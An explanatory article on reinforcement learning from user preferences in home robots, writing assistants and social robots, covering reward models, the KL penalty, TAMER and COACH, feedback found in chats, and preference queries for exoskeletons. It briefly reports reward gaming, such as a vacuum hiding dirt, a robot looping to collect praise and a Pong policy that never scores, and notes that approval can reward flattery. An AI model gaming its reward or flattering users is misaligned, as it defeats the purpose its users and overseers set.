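# Reinforcement learning from user preferences in interactive robots and assistants

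## How a machine learns from the person using it

Reinforcement learning from user preferences trains robots and software assistants by trial and error, using a score based on how users respond to them. The system uses people's choices, corrections, ratings and replies to estimate what they like, and training shifts its behaviour accordingly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer defines the score beforehand.

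Engineers turned to users partly because scores for everyday tasks are hard to write. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera detects no dirt, and so can earn it by covering the dirt up. Even a sound score leaves out individual preferences. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that robots will always need some tuning to their users' personal preferences, however much training they had beforehand. The assumption seems plausible, since it is hard to see how a factory could know details such as where a given household keeps its laptop.

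Suppose a home robot carries cups of coffee from the kitchen to a desk with an open laptop. It takes the shortest path, which runs over the keyboard, but its owner would rather it went around, even if the coffee arrives a little later. Or suppose a writing assistant drafts emails and explains things for a user who wants short, plain answers, but it tends to produce five polished paragraphs. Neither machine is broken, and other users might be quite happy with both.

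### States, actions and rewards

The *state* is the situation in which the system has to choose. For the robot it includes the positions of the arm, the cup and the laptop; for the assistant it is the conversation so far. An *action* is what the system does next, such as a small movement of the arm or a written answer. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each state. After every action the system receives a *reward*, a single number for how good that step was. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return on average. In the notation of Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, slightly simplified:

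return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.95 and delivering the cup earns 10. The straight path delivers it on the fifth step, for a return of 8.1, and the detour delivers it on the eighth, for a return of 7.0. The robot therefore maximizes its return by carrying the cup over the laptop. If the reward also includes a penalty of 4 for each step with a cup above the laptop, and the straight path has two such steps, the third and the fourth, its return falls to 1.1 and the detour becomes the better path. The robot chose the straight path because its reward lacked this penalty, which only the owner knew to include.

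For the assistant the sum often has a single entry: one answer, one reward.

Many training methods use the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in the same state. If the robot averages a return of 4 from the kitchen door, and turning left there leads to a return of 7, then turning left has an advantage of 3 and training makes it more likely. Methods also differ in the records they can use. Some learn only from *on-policy data*, produced by the current version of the policy. Others can reuse older records, which usually makes training less stable, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, but requires less interaction, which matters when a person has to take part.

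### The cycle of acting and reacting

Nobody hands the robot those numbers. The owner sees a full cup pass over the keyboard and says "careful", or pushes the arm aside. Learning from such moments runs in a cycle:

1. The system acts according to its current policy.
2. The user reacts, for instance with a comparison (a statement that one of two behaviours is better), a correction or a rating.
3. The system uses the reaction to estimate what the user wants. Usually this means fitting a *reward model*, which predicts how much the user would like any given behaviour.
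4. Training updates the policy so that its behaviour scores higher on the reward model, and the new policy goes back to work.

The third step is useful because a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, and no one will sit through them. The user's reaction could itself serve as the reward, but only for attempts the user watches, whereas a reward model can score attempts that no person ever saw. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games in this way, with people judging less than 1% of what the policies did.

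The system usually needs new comparisons throughout training, because a changed policy produces behaviour that was not in the reward model's training data. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, a policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, and played endless identical rallies. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that the need for new comparisons depends on the task. For summaries of online posts, people preferred the policy trained with new comparisons 71% of the time. For matters of style, such as making a story's continuation more cheerful, comparisons collected only at the start worked just as well. A preference for short, plain answers seems closer to a matter of style, which is mildly encouraging for the writing assistant, though the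 judgments in that study came from hired labelers and not from one user.

### Turning a choice into a number

Say the assistant offers its user a three-sentence reply, A, and a five-paragraph reply, B, and she picks A. To learn from this the system needs a link between rewards, which it cannot observe, and choices, which it can. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

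P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that the reward model assigns to the two replies. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 that she chooses A. If A's reward exceeds B's by 2, then exp(-2) is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 gives a probability of about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. For a robot, each option is a short clip of movement, and its reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

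Fitting the model means adjusting r to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. With a gap of 2 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.13 if she picks A and 2.13 if she picks B, so the choices the model rated least likely change it most. Because the formula uses only the gap between rewards, adding 100 to every reward would change nothing, and a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

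The formula allows for some inconsistency, but too little when the gap is large. At a gap of 10, it leaves almost no room for accidental answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps predictions at 0.95.

Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing behaviors than when giving them numerical scores. In their simulated robot tasks, models trained to predict comparisons worked much better than models trained to predict scores. In the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

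### Keeping the policy close to where it started

A reward model is only an estimate, and it is at its worst on behaviour unlike anything the user has judged. Training that pushed its score as high as possible would soon arrive there. The standard training objective therefore has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] - β KL(π, π_ref)

In the first part, x is the user's request, y is the answer and E[…] is the average over requests and over the answers that the policy gives, so E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward. The second part is the *KL penalty*. Here π is the new policy and π_ref is the reference policy, typically a frozen copy of the model from before this training. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies are by averaging log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the new policy produces. An answer whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.04 contributes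 log 4, or about 1.4. The coefficient β multiplies the divergence, so at β = 0.1 this answer needs about 0.14 in extra reward to offset its penalty.

The effect of β is easiest to see in the policy that solves the problem exactly. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models shows that this policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the writing assistant has only two possible replies, a long one with a probability of 90% and a short one with a probability of 10%, and the short one's reward is higher by 2. The short reply's probability rises to 23% with β = 2, 45% with β = 1, and 86% with β = 0.5. A smaller β therefore moves the assistant further from its old behavior and makes it depend more on the reward model being right.

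Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty when training a language model on human comparisons. They said it keeps some variety in the answers and holds the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. In one experiment, they found that the further the policy could move from its starting point, the more reward it collected and the less natural its text became.

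According to Lambert, several 2026 recipes for training models to reason and use tools omit the penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Much of that training bases the reward on a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and such checks are much harder for policies to exploit than reward models are. No mechanical check exists for whether an answer is plain enough for a particular user, so the case for the penalty is stronger when a machine learns from its user, and probably strongest when the reward model is based on only a few reactions from one person.

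### General training, personal adaptation and memory

When a company announces that its assistant "learns from you", it may mean any of several quite different things.

In general training, which happens before release, the developer gathers judgments from many people, fits one reward model to them and ships one policy to everybody. The people disagree, often a lot. When Ziegler and colleagues judged batches of four texts themselves, they picked the same favourite about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They matched their hired labelers on only 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the summaries. A single reward model cannot represent these differences. If 70% of raters prefer the fuller answer and 30% the shorter, the comparison formula fits a reward gap of 0.85, the same gap it would fit if every rater mildly preferred longer answers. The model therefore favours the longer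 answer even for users who want a short one.

Personal adaptation changes a neural network's weights, the numbers inside it, after release, based on one user's reactions. These weights may belong to the policy itself, to a reward model kept for that user, or to an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model.

Memory changes no weights; the assistant stores the sentence "keep answers short and plain" and places it in front of each new conversation. In the terms used above, memory alters only the state, unlike adaptation, which alters the policy. A stored instruction takes effect at once, and the user can read it and delete it. But it works only as well as general training has taught the model to follow such instructions, and it holds only what someone has put into words. The robot's owner can say "keep away from the laptop", but she would have trouble saying how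 many centimetres of clearance justify how many seconds of delay. A few corrections to the arm's path may convey that better.

One product can use all of these methods together, and they look alike from the outside. An evaluator can test the system by deleting the stored text and repeating the request. If the system goes back to writing five paragraphs, it was relying on the stored text and had not learned the user's preference.

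### Where the method came from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the field's intellectual roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Knox and Stone (2008) tested an early working system, TAMER, on the game Tetris. A trainer watched the pieces fall and sent signals of approval or disapproval. The program fitted a simple linear model to those signals and chose the placement the model predicted the trainer would like best. It considered only the next reward, not the total future reward, on the theory that a person who approves of a move has already thought about where it leads.

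Nine people trained Knox and Stone's game-playing program, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while an earlier learning program had needed 120 games to reach 50. It improved little after that, whereas programs that learned from the game's own score eventually cleared thousands of lines, and in one case more than half a million, after 1,500 games or more. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the program further. This tradeoff between fast learning and limited final performance still looks familiar. Knox and Stone also remarked that the right policy for a machine that serves people can depend on the person, and that trainers raise their standards as the machine improves. A later method, COACH, accounts for these rising standards by treating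 feedback as an advantage, a judgment relative to what the policy currently does.

Preference-based reinforcement learning replaced approval signals with comparisons. Two groups, led by Akrour and by Cheng, introduced it independently in 2011. These early systems were small. Some of Akrour's tasks had four degrees of freedom, and engineers hand-picked the features the reward could depend on. Christiano and colleagues removed that restriction in 2017 by using deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. People compared clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per judgment. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks, but it fell short on several Atari games even with 5,500. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour,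 although nobody had a reward function for backflips. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2019.

In all of this work, trainers and contractors gave their judgments in an experiment, and the people who might later use the result took no part. Since then, developers have begun to train deployed systems on data from their use. Software assistants learn from the conversations people have with them. In robotics, *π*0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a method that improves a large robot model with demonstrations, its own attempts at the job and interventions by experts who take over when it errs. Such training can still be general rather than personal, since what a system learns from one user's reactions may go into a model that serves everyone.

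## Choosing which user reactions to learn from

In one morning, the owner of the coffee robot might say "careful", push its arm aside, praise it once and frown at it several times without noticing. The person with the writing assistant deletes a paragraph, asks for a shorter version and never touches the rating buttons. Each reaction contains some information about what the user wants. The developer has to decide which ones to record and what to conclude from them, and the candidates differ a good deal:

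| Reaction | What it reveals | Cost to the user | When it arrives | How it typically misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two behaviours the user prefers, but not why | A few seconds for short clips, longer for full answers | Only when the system asks | Both options may be bad, or the user may choose on a surface feature such as length |
| Rating or thumbs | Approval of a whole answer or session | One click, but it interrupts the work | Afterwards, if at all | Few people rate, and approval can reward flattery |
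| Praise or scolding during a task | Whether the latest behaviour pleased the user | Constant watching | Within about a second | The user's standard rises, or the system credits the wrong movement |
| Correction | A better behaviour, or at least a direction of change | Attention, and some effort or skill | During the act or just after it | A rough push includes accidental movement |
| Spoken remark | A reason, sometimes a general rule | A sentence | Within seconds | "Careful" could refer to the laptop, the speed or the cup |
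| Follow-up message | What the last answer got wrong or left out | Nothing extra | With the next message | A new request can look like a complaint, and satisfied users often just leave |
| Edit kept or deleted | Which parts were usable | Nothing extra | Minutes to days later | People keep text they have not checked and delete good text when plans change |
| Reading of attention or emotion | Whether the user looks interested or pleased | No effort, but some privacy | Continuously | A smile may have another cause, and interest is not learning |

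The reactions that take users no effort tend to be the hardest to interpret. A click on a thumbs button is both easy and clear, but hardly anyone clicks. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which Nam and colleagues attribute to people having little reason to interrupt their work. Acceptance rates, the share of suggestions that users keep, have proved useful for code completion, where a developer either takes a suggestion or ignores it. They are less useful for conversation, because a developer can read an explanation and fix the bug without accepting any suggestion.

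For the coffee robot, corrections are probably the best main source of feedback. A push shows that the user disapproves and which way they want the robot to move, and its timing indicates when the problem began. For the writing assistant, follow-up messages and edits are the natural choice, with an occasional comparison to check that the system has interpreted them correctly.

### What a trainer means by "good"

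Praise can teach a robot the wrong behavior, even though it looks like the easiest reaction to use. Suppose the owner says "good" whenever the robot does something she likes, and the developer counts each "good" as a reward of 1 and adds up the rewards over the whole attempt. The robot can then raise its return by steering the cup around the laptop, backing up and steering around it again, although the owner only meant to comment on the movement. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops positive reward cycles and cite earlier studies that ran into them.

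TAMER, the system that Knox and Stone tested on Tetris, avoids the loop because it takes the action with the highest predicted feedback and does not add up feedback over time. In effect, it treats feedback as a judgment of the action's long-run worth, written Q\*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. This value does not depend on how the robot currently behaves, so the same movement in the same place should get the same feedback in the first week and the tenth.

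COACH drops that assumption and treats feedback as an advantage:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) - V^π(s)

Here Q^π is the expected return from taking action a and then following the current policy π, and V^π is the expected return from following π throughout. As the policy improves, V^π rises, so an action that was better than average may become worse than average. COACH changes the policy's weights θ directly, without a reward model, by α · f · ∇log π(a|s), where f is the feedback and α sets the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Without feedback, the weights stay the same.

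To find out which account fits people better, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. Participants rated each step on a slider from -50 to 50. In the first two rounds, depending on the participant's group, the dog went straight through the green squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. On average, participants rated its first step +9.8 if they had previously seen the dog cross the green squares, -18.3 if they had seen it take the roundabout route, and -10.8 if they had seen it take the best route.

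This is strong evidence against a fixed standard, but it does not quite match the advantage formula either. An action that a policy always takes has an advantage of zero, because Q^π and V^π are equal. People whose dog had always taken the roundabout route should therefore have been neutral, but they were clearly negative. Perhaps they were annoyed that the dog had learned nothing.

The difference matters once the coffee robot has improved. Suppose its owner assigns a value of 1 to going over the laptop, 4 to passing close to its edge and 7 to taking a wide detour. At first the robot nearly always goes over the laptop, so V^π is about 1. When it tries the close pass, the advantage is +3 and she says "good". A month later it nearly always takes the detour, so V^π is about 7. The close pass now has an advantage of -3, and she says "no". COACH correctly makes the close pass more likely after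 the first reaction and less likely after the second. TAMER treats both reactions as measurements of one fixed quantity, so it averages them to zero, which is wrong for both periods.

Fading praise can also make a robot trained with TAMER abandon an action its owner still likes. Suppose the owner gives praise by pressing a button, and the robot counts the presses. Early on she presses six times for the wide detour and three times for the close pass, so TAMER predicts 6 and 3 and the robot takes the detour. Once the detour is routine, she presses only once. If each new signal moves the prediction halfway towards it, the detour's score drops from 6 to 3.5 and then to 2.25, which is below 3, so the robot switches to the close pass. The owner will scold it and the scores will recover, but only after the robot has carried a few more cups close to the keyboard. Under COACH, each single press would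 have made the detour slightly more likely.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay put when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove off. In their wider comparison, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. The test favoured COACH because one of the co-authors did all the training and deliberately gave less praise over time. An untrained owner might see a smaller difference.

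Both methods also have to work out which movement the person was reacting to. Trainers typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and a robot that chooses a movement every 33 milliseconds has made 6 to 24 more choices by then. COACH assigns the feedback to the action a fixed number of steps back, whereas TAMER spreads it over recent actions. MacGlashan and colleagues used a delay of 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which presents a later version of COACH, reports that a delay of just over one second worked for its task and trainer. Developers should therefore measure the delay for their own task and trainers rather than copy it from a paper.

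One weakness of COACH is that the trainer has to know how the robot currently behaves, which she can only judge by watching it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges when the feedback exactly equals the advantage, but no real owner will give feedback that precise. Praise also goes out of date, because a "good" from March means better than the robot's behaviour in March. Training on it in June could push the robot back towards a mediocre route, so it is worth storing the policy version with every reaction.

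The simpler reading of user feedback is fine when the standard is fixed. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), for example, children teach a robot by marking its answers right (+1) or wrong (-1), and a right answer stays right however much the robot improves.

### How often people react in ordinary chats

Many users of a writing assistant react to its responses in their next message, although they have no button for scolding it. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) examined 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. After removing offensive and non-English conversations, they found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223, about a third.

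Those 77 chats contained 101 pieces of feedback. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37, asked for clarification in 24, pointed out an error and explained how to fix it in 18, and pointed out an error without explaining how to fix it in 13. Only 9 were praise. This imbalance makes sense because users may get a better answer by correcting the assistant, but not by thanking it. Most of the million chats in the full collection were too short to include, so the researchers' automatic search found feedback in only about 12% of them.

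Other counts vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In 30 of the 34 that came from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models, the user's second message contained feedback. Liu and colleagues count even a request to label a chart's axis, because it implies that the first answer fell short. Nam and colleagues looked for emotional tone instead and found it in only 8% of the Google developers' turns (7% negative and 1% positive). A calm "make it shorter" would probably count as feedback only under the broader definition, which is more useful for an assistant that is trying to learn a user's style.

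Automatic detection makes many mistakes. On the hand-labelled chats, the language model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. But it never confused praise with complaint, and many of its errors were debatable. For example, one user asked a model how it worked and then whether he could build it on his own computer, which might be a complaint about a thin answer or a new question. Nam and colleagues' software classified pasted error messages as anger until they separated the user's own words from the logs.

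A model can learn the wrong lesson even from a reaction that the software identifies correctly. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised a model for going along with an improper request, or to coax it further past its safety rules. *WildReward* (2026), which describes a set of about 186,000 reactions taken from WildChat, notes that users also often complain when a model correctly refuses a request. Refusals made up under 3% of answers in the chats that Liu and colleagues sampled, so this second problem affects little of the data, but wrong lessons about refusals could do the most harm.

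A follow-up question can signal either interest or dissatisfaction. *WildReward* treats a relevant one as mild approval, on the theory that an interested user keeps going, and this enlarged its set of positive examples by 29%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for something that the answer should have contained as negative. Both choices are reasonable, but the two kinds of question are hard to tell apart, and a classifier that confuses them will reward answers that should be penalized or penalize answers that should be rewarded.

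A developer also has to separate personal wishes from general faults. In a later paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model sort critical reactions by whether they would apply to anyone asking the same question. The model classified about 48% as applying to anyone. The rest included reactions like that of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Developers should leave such reactions out of general training and use them to adapt the system to the individual user.

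The same researchers tested whether complaints help to repair an answer. Models revised 1,000 real answers with and without the user's reaction. A small model resolved the complaint in 53% of cases with the reaction and 26% without it, and a larger model did so in 89% and 70%. Another model judged whether the complaint was resolved, and on real chats its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The result is more convincing for answers that the researchers had damaged on purpose, where agreement was 0.81. The small model fixed 78% of those faults with feedback and 43% without.

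They also found that a model asked to pick the better of two revisions often chose wrongly. On real chats, when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A developer who lets such a judge decide whether follow-up messages are worth using could easily discard a good source of feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) points out that most usable feedback in earlier collections came from short retries and terse follow-ups, and suggests that interface aids could draw out more detail.

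### Robots that learn from attention and performance

Robots for teaching, therapy and companionship tend to learn from a person's visible reactions or performance, because a four-year-old will not type a follow-up message and a child in therapy may not be able to rate a session.

The usual method uses a table, which has to be small because one child provides so few examples. Each row is a state, such as "the child answered and looks lively", each column is an action, and each cell holds an estimate of the return from taking that action in that state. After every action, the robot computes a reward from the child's face or answers and adjusts the cell. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

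In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016) had a robot, Tega, play Spanish word games with children aged 3 to 5 in preschool classrooms over two months. They used a table of 24 states and 7 actions. The actions were emotional responses, from excitement to a yawn, plus doing nothing. Software estimated the child's engagement and *valence* (how positive the expression was), and the reward was 60% engagement and 40% valence.

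The researchers analysed 18 of the 34 children who began, half with the learning robot and half with one whose responses stayed fixed. Between the first and last sessions, valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other, on a scale from -100 to 100. The children learned some Spanish, but Gordon and colleagues did not compare the two groups' learning, so the learning robot may have become better company without teaching more Spanish than the other.

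Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*. Over three months, the same kind of robot swapped stories with English learners aged 4 to 6 in six to eight weekly sessions. It chose storybooks by the difficulty of their words and sentences. Half of the reward came from engagement, based on the child's expression and whether the child answered questions, and half from learning, based on the phrases the child used when retelling the story.

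Of the 67 children, 22 had the learning robot, 22 had a robot with a fixed curriculum and 23 had no robot. In a test of 25 unfamiliar words, the error rate fell from 74% to 51% with the learning robot, from 75% to 61% with the fixed curriculum, and from 79% to 75% without a robot. The learning robot's advantage over the fixed curriculum was about two and a half words, a modest gain but the best evidence among these studies that such personalisation helps people learn. It is less clear how much of the gain came from a well-trained policy, because the robot had tried each of the 120 cells in its table fewer than four times on average, and its estimates were still changing at the end.

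In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism*, Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) based the robot's reward on the child's performance instead. They placed a robot in the homes of 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7 for an average of 41 days. It offered ten kinds of maths game at five levels of difficulty. A game at level 4 earned a reward of 4 if the child made no more than five mistakes and -4 otherwise, so the robot looked for the hardest level each child could manage. It needed more than 100 games to begin settling on a level.

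The children gained about 7 points on each of two standard maths tests, but there was no control group, and all of them were also in full-time education and therapy. They improved whether or not the robot had adapted to them, so it is hard to attribute the gains to the adaptation. Among the seven children with usable video, those suited to a low difficulty level were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that these children, who struggle most, had to sit through many games that were too hard while the robot searched for their level by trial and error.

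More data would shorten the search for actions a user likes, but other projects rarely collect the right kind. *Toward Personalized Social Robots for Child Well-being* (2026) observes that studies of social robots typically end each session with one satisfaction questionnaire. The questionnaire shows whether the session went well overall, but not which of the robot's actions the child liked, so a new robot has little useful data to start from.

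### When engagement stands in for learning or wellbeing

A camera can measure engagement every second, whereas learning takes weeks to show. This makes engagement attractive as a reward, but the measurement is weaker than it looks. Park and colleagues found that children looked livelier just before answering a question than before ignoring one, but across both robot groups the effect size was only 0.095, close to no relationship. In the study by Gordon and colleagues, the yawn was the only robot behaviour that clearly changed engagement. It lowered engagement but raised valence, the other part of the reward, and neither change shows whether the child was learning Spanish.

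Adding a measure of learning helps, but the weights can still produce odd results. Under the reward that Park and colleagues used, the robot earns 50 points if a child looks very lively, answers a question and later repeats only easy phrases. It earns 0 if the child looks quiet, does not answer and later uses a new word in a demanding sentence, even though the second child has learned more. The researchers reasonably included engagement to stop the robot from always choosing the hardest book, but this also penalises quiet concentration.

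What engages a child can conflict with what the child needs, even when engagement is measured accurately. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already had Qrobot, a commercial penguin-shaped robot, at home. Half of the children kept the robot for eight weeks, while the parents of the other half put it away. The children who kept it became less anxious, but those without it improved more in social motivation, reading other people's emotions and empathy. Meng and colleagues do not describe Qrobot as learning from the children, so the trial is about the effects of an engaging robot rather than reinforcement learning.

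The parents knew which group they were in, and they supplied the ratings of social motivation and empathy. Parents in 11 of the 18 families that put the robot away and stayed in the trial also reported doing more with their child, such as reading or going outdoors. This extra time together may explain much of the improvement. The finding is no less relevant for that, because an engaging robot may displace time with parents.

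A robot rewarded for engagement would receive more reward for every extra hour in the first group and would record nothing when a child played with a sibling in the next room. Its developer has to get that information another way, such as by putting the robot away for a few weeks and testing the children without it.

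## Learning one person's preferences from a few comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for their simulated robot tasks, but the owner of the coffee robot may answer only five before she loses patience. Five answers can still be useful if the system starts with a limited set of plausible preferences and asks questions that distinguish between them. Earlier users' answers can help define that set.

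### Updating on each answer

Suppose the developer expects owners to care mainly about either speed or distance from the laptop. The robot knows nothing about its owner, so it gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. It then shows her two paths, the straight one over the laptop and the detour. The detour's reward is 2 higher than the straight path's if she cares about distance, and 2 lower if she cares about speed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2 gives a 0.88 probability of choosing the path with the higher reward, so an owner who cares about distance picks the detour 88% of the time, and one who cares about speed picks it 12% of the time.

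She picks the detour. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that it gave to her choice, then rescales the results to sum to one:

P(distance | detour) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

The 0.88 becomes the starting point for the next question. If she picks the detour again, the probability that she cares about distance rises to 0.98. If she picks the straight path instead, the two answers cancel and the probability returns to 0.50.

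Under this rule, only the difference between the two counts matters, so five detours and three straight paths give 0.98, just as two detours and no straight paths do. That confidence is hard to believe in the first case, because under the model an owner who cares about distance would choose the straight path three or more times out of eight only about 6% of the time. Such a record suggests that the right hypothesis is missing from the list. Perhaps she wants the detour only when the cup is full. Bayes' rule cannot add this hypothesis, because it only divides probability among the hypotheses that the developer supplied.

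Real systems therefore use many more hypotheses. They often write the reward of a path as a weighted sum of its features, such as how long it takes and how close it comes to the laptop, and treat every possible set of weights w as a hypothesis. The update is the same as before, but with thousands of candidate sets of weights instead of two hypotheses.

### Choosing the next question

With so few answers available, the robot should not waste a question. Suppose it can ask any of these three:

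| Question | Chance of the first option if she cares about speed | Chance of the first option if she cares about distance | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path over the laptop, or the detour? | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| Quick path clear of the laptop, or slow path over it? | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0 bits |
| Two almost identical detours? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

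The question about a quick, clear path is useless because both hypotheses give each answer the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the probabilities of both hypotheses by the same number, which cancels when they are rescaled to sum to 1. Even if she unexpectedly chooses the slow path that passes over the laptop, the probabilities stay at 0.5 each.

The table's last two columns hold scores from two rules for picking questions. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues studied one of them, volume removal, in 2017. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes the robot as asking the question that should eliminate as much as possible of the space of candidate weights. The elimination is gradual, so a hypothesis that gave her answer a probability of 0.12 keeps 12% of its weight. In the form used by *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, the expected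 loss for a two-option question is 2p(1 - p), where p is the predicted chance that she picks the first option. This is highest when p is 0.5. The rule therefore rates the question about two identical detours as highly as the laptop question, although her choice between the detours would be random. *APReL* notes that volume removal often shows people very similar movements in practice.

Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from the person:

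information gain = H(answer) - E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. It equals 1 bit for a 50-50 answer and 0.53 bits for an 88-12 answer. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about her answer, and the second measures how unsure it would remain if it knew her preferences. For the laptop question the gain is 1 - 0.53, or 0.47 bits. For the identical detours it is 1 - 1, or 0 bits. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) favours this rule partly because it produces questions that people find easier to answer.

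Choosing questions by information gain can still lead the robot to ask about details that don't affect its behaviour. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the owner values distance three times or five times as much as speed. If the desk allows only two paths and the detour is better under both weightings, the answer would not change the cup's path. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, therefore choose questions that distinguish between behaviours instead of between weights. Their method did better than ordinary information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a language task.

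Searching for the best question also takes computing time, during which the user has to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduce the wait by choosing several questions at once, but their method then can't use the answer to one question to choose another in the same batch.

### Walkers who choose their own gait

Some of the best tests of these methods with real users have involved exoskeletons, which are powered frames worn on the body. A wearer can feel which of two gaits is more comfortable but would struggle to score either one, and no instrument measures comfort directly.

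The usual model here is a *Gaussian process*. It treats comfort as an unknown smooth function of the settings and keeps an estimate and a margin of error for each setting. If a wearer likes steps of 14 cm, the estimate for 14.5 cm rises almost as much, while the estimate for 18 cm barely changes. Each comparison therefore also provides information about settings the wearer has not tried.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used this model to set the step length of Atalante, an exoskeleton used without crutches. Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, compared each gait with the one before and could also suggest a longer or shorter step. To choose the next gait, the program randomly drew one comfort curve that fitted the answers so far and tried the step length at its peak. The plausible curves differed widely at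 first, so the program tried a wide range of step lengths. As the curves became more similar, most trials fell near the wearer's favourite.

Afterwards, each person walked with the gaits that the model rated best, average and worst, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them as the model had. A random ranking would match one time in six, so three matches are unlikely to be luck. But the model had rated these gaits far apart, so the test is better evidence that the program could tell good gaits from bad ones than that it had found the best one.

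Adding more settings makes the search much harder. Six settings with ten values each give a million combinations, too many for the program to update after every answer. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, avoided this problem by searching along one line at a time. Each new line ran in a random direction through the current favourite, and the program updated only the points on that line and the gaits it already had feedback on. Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits in about an hour and gave at most 29 comparisons, plus suggestions.

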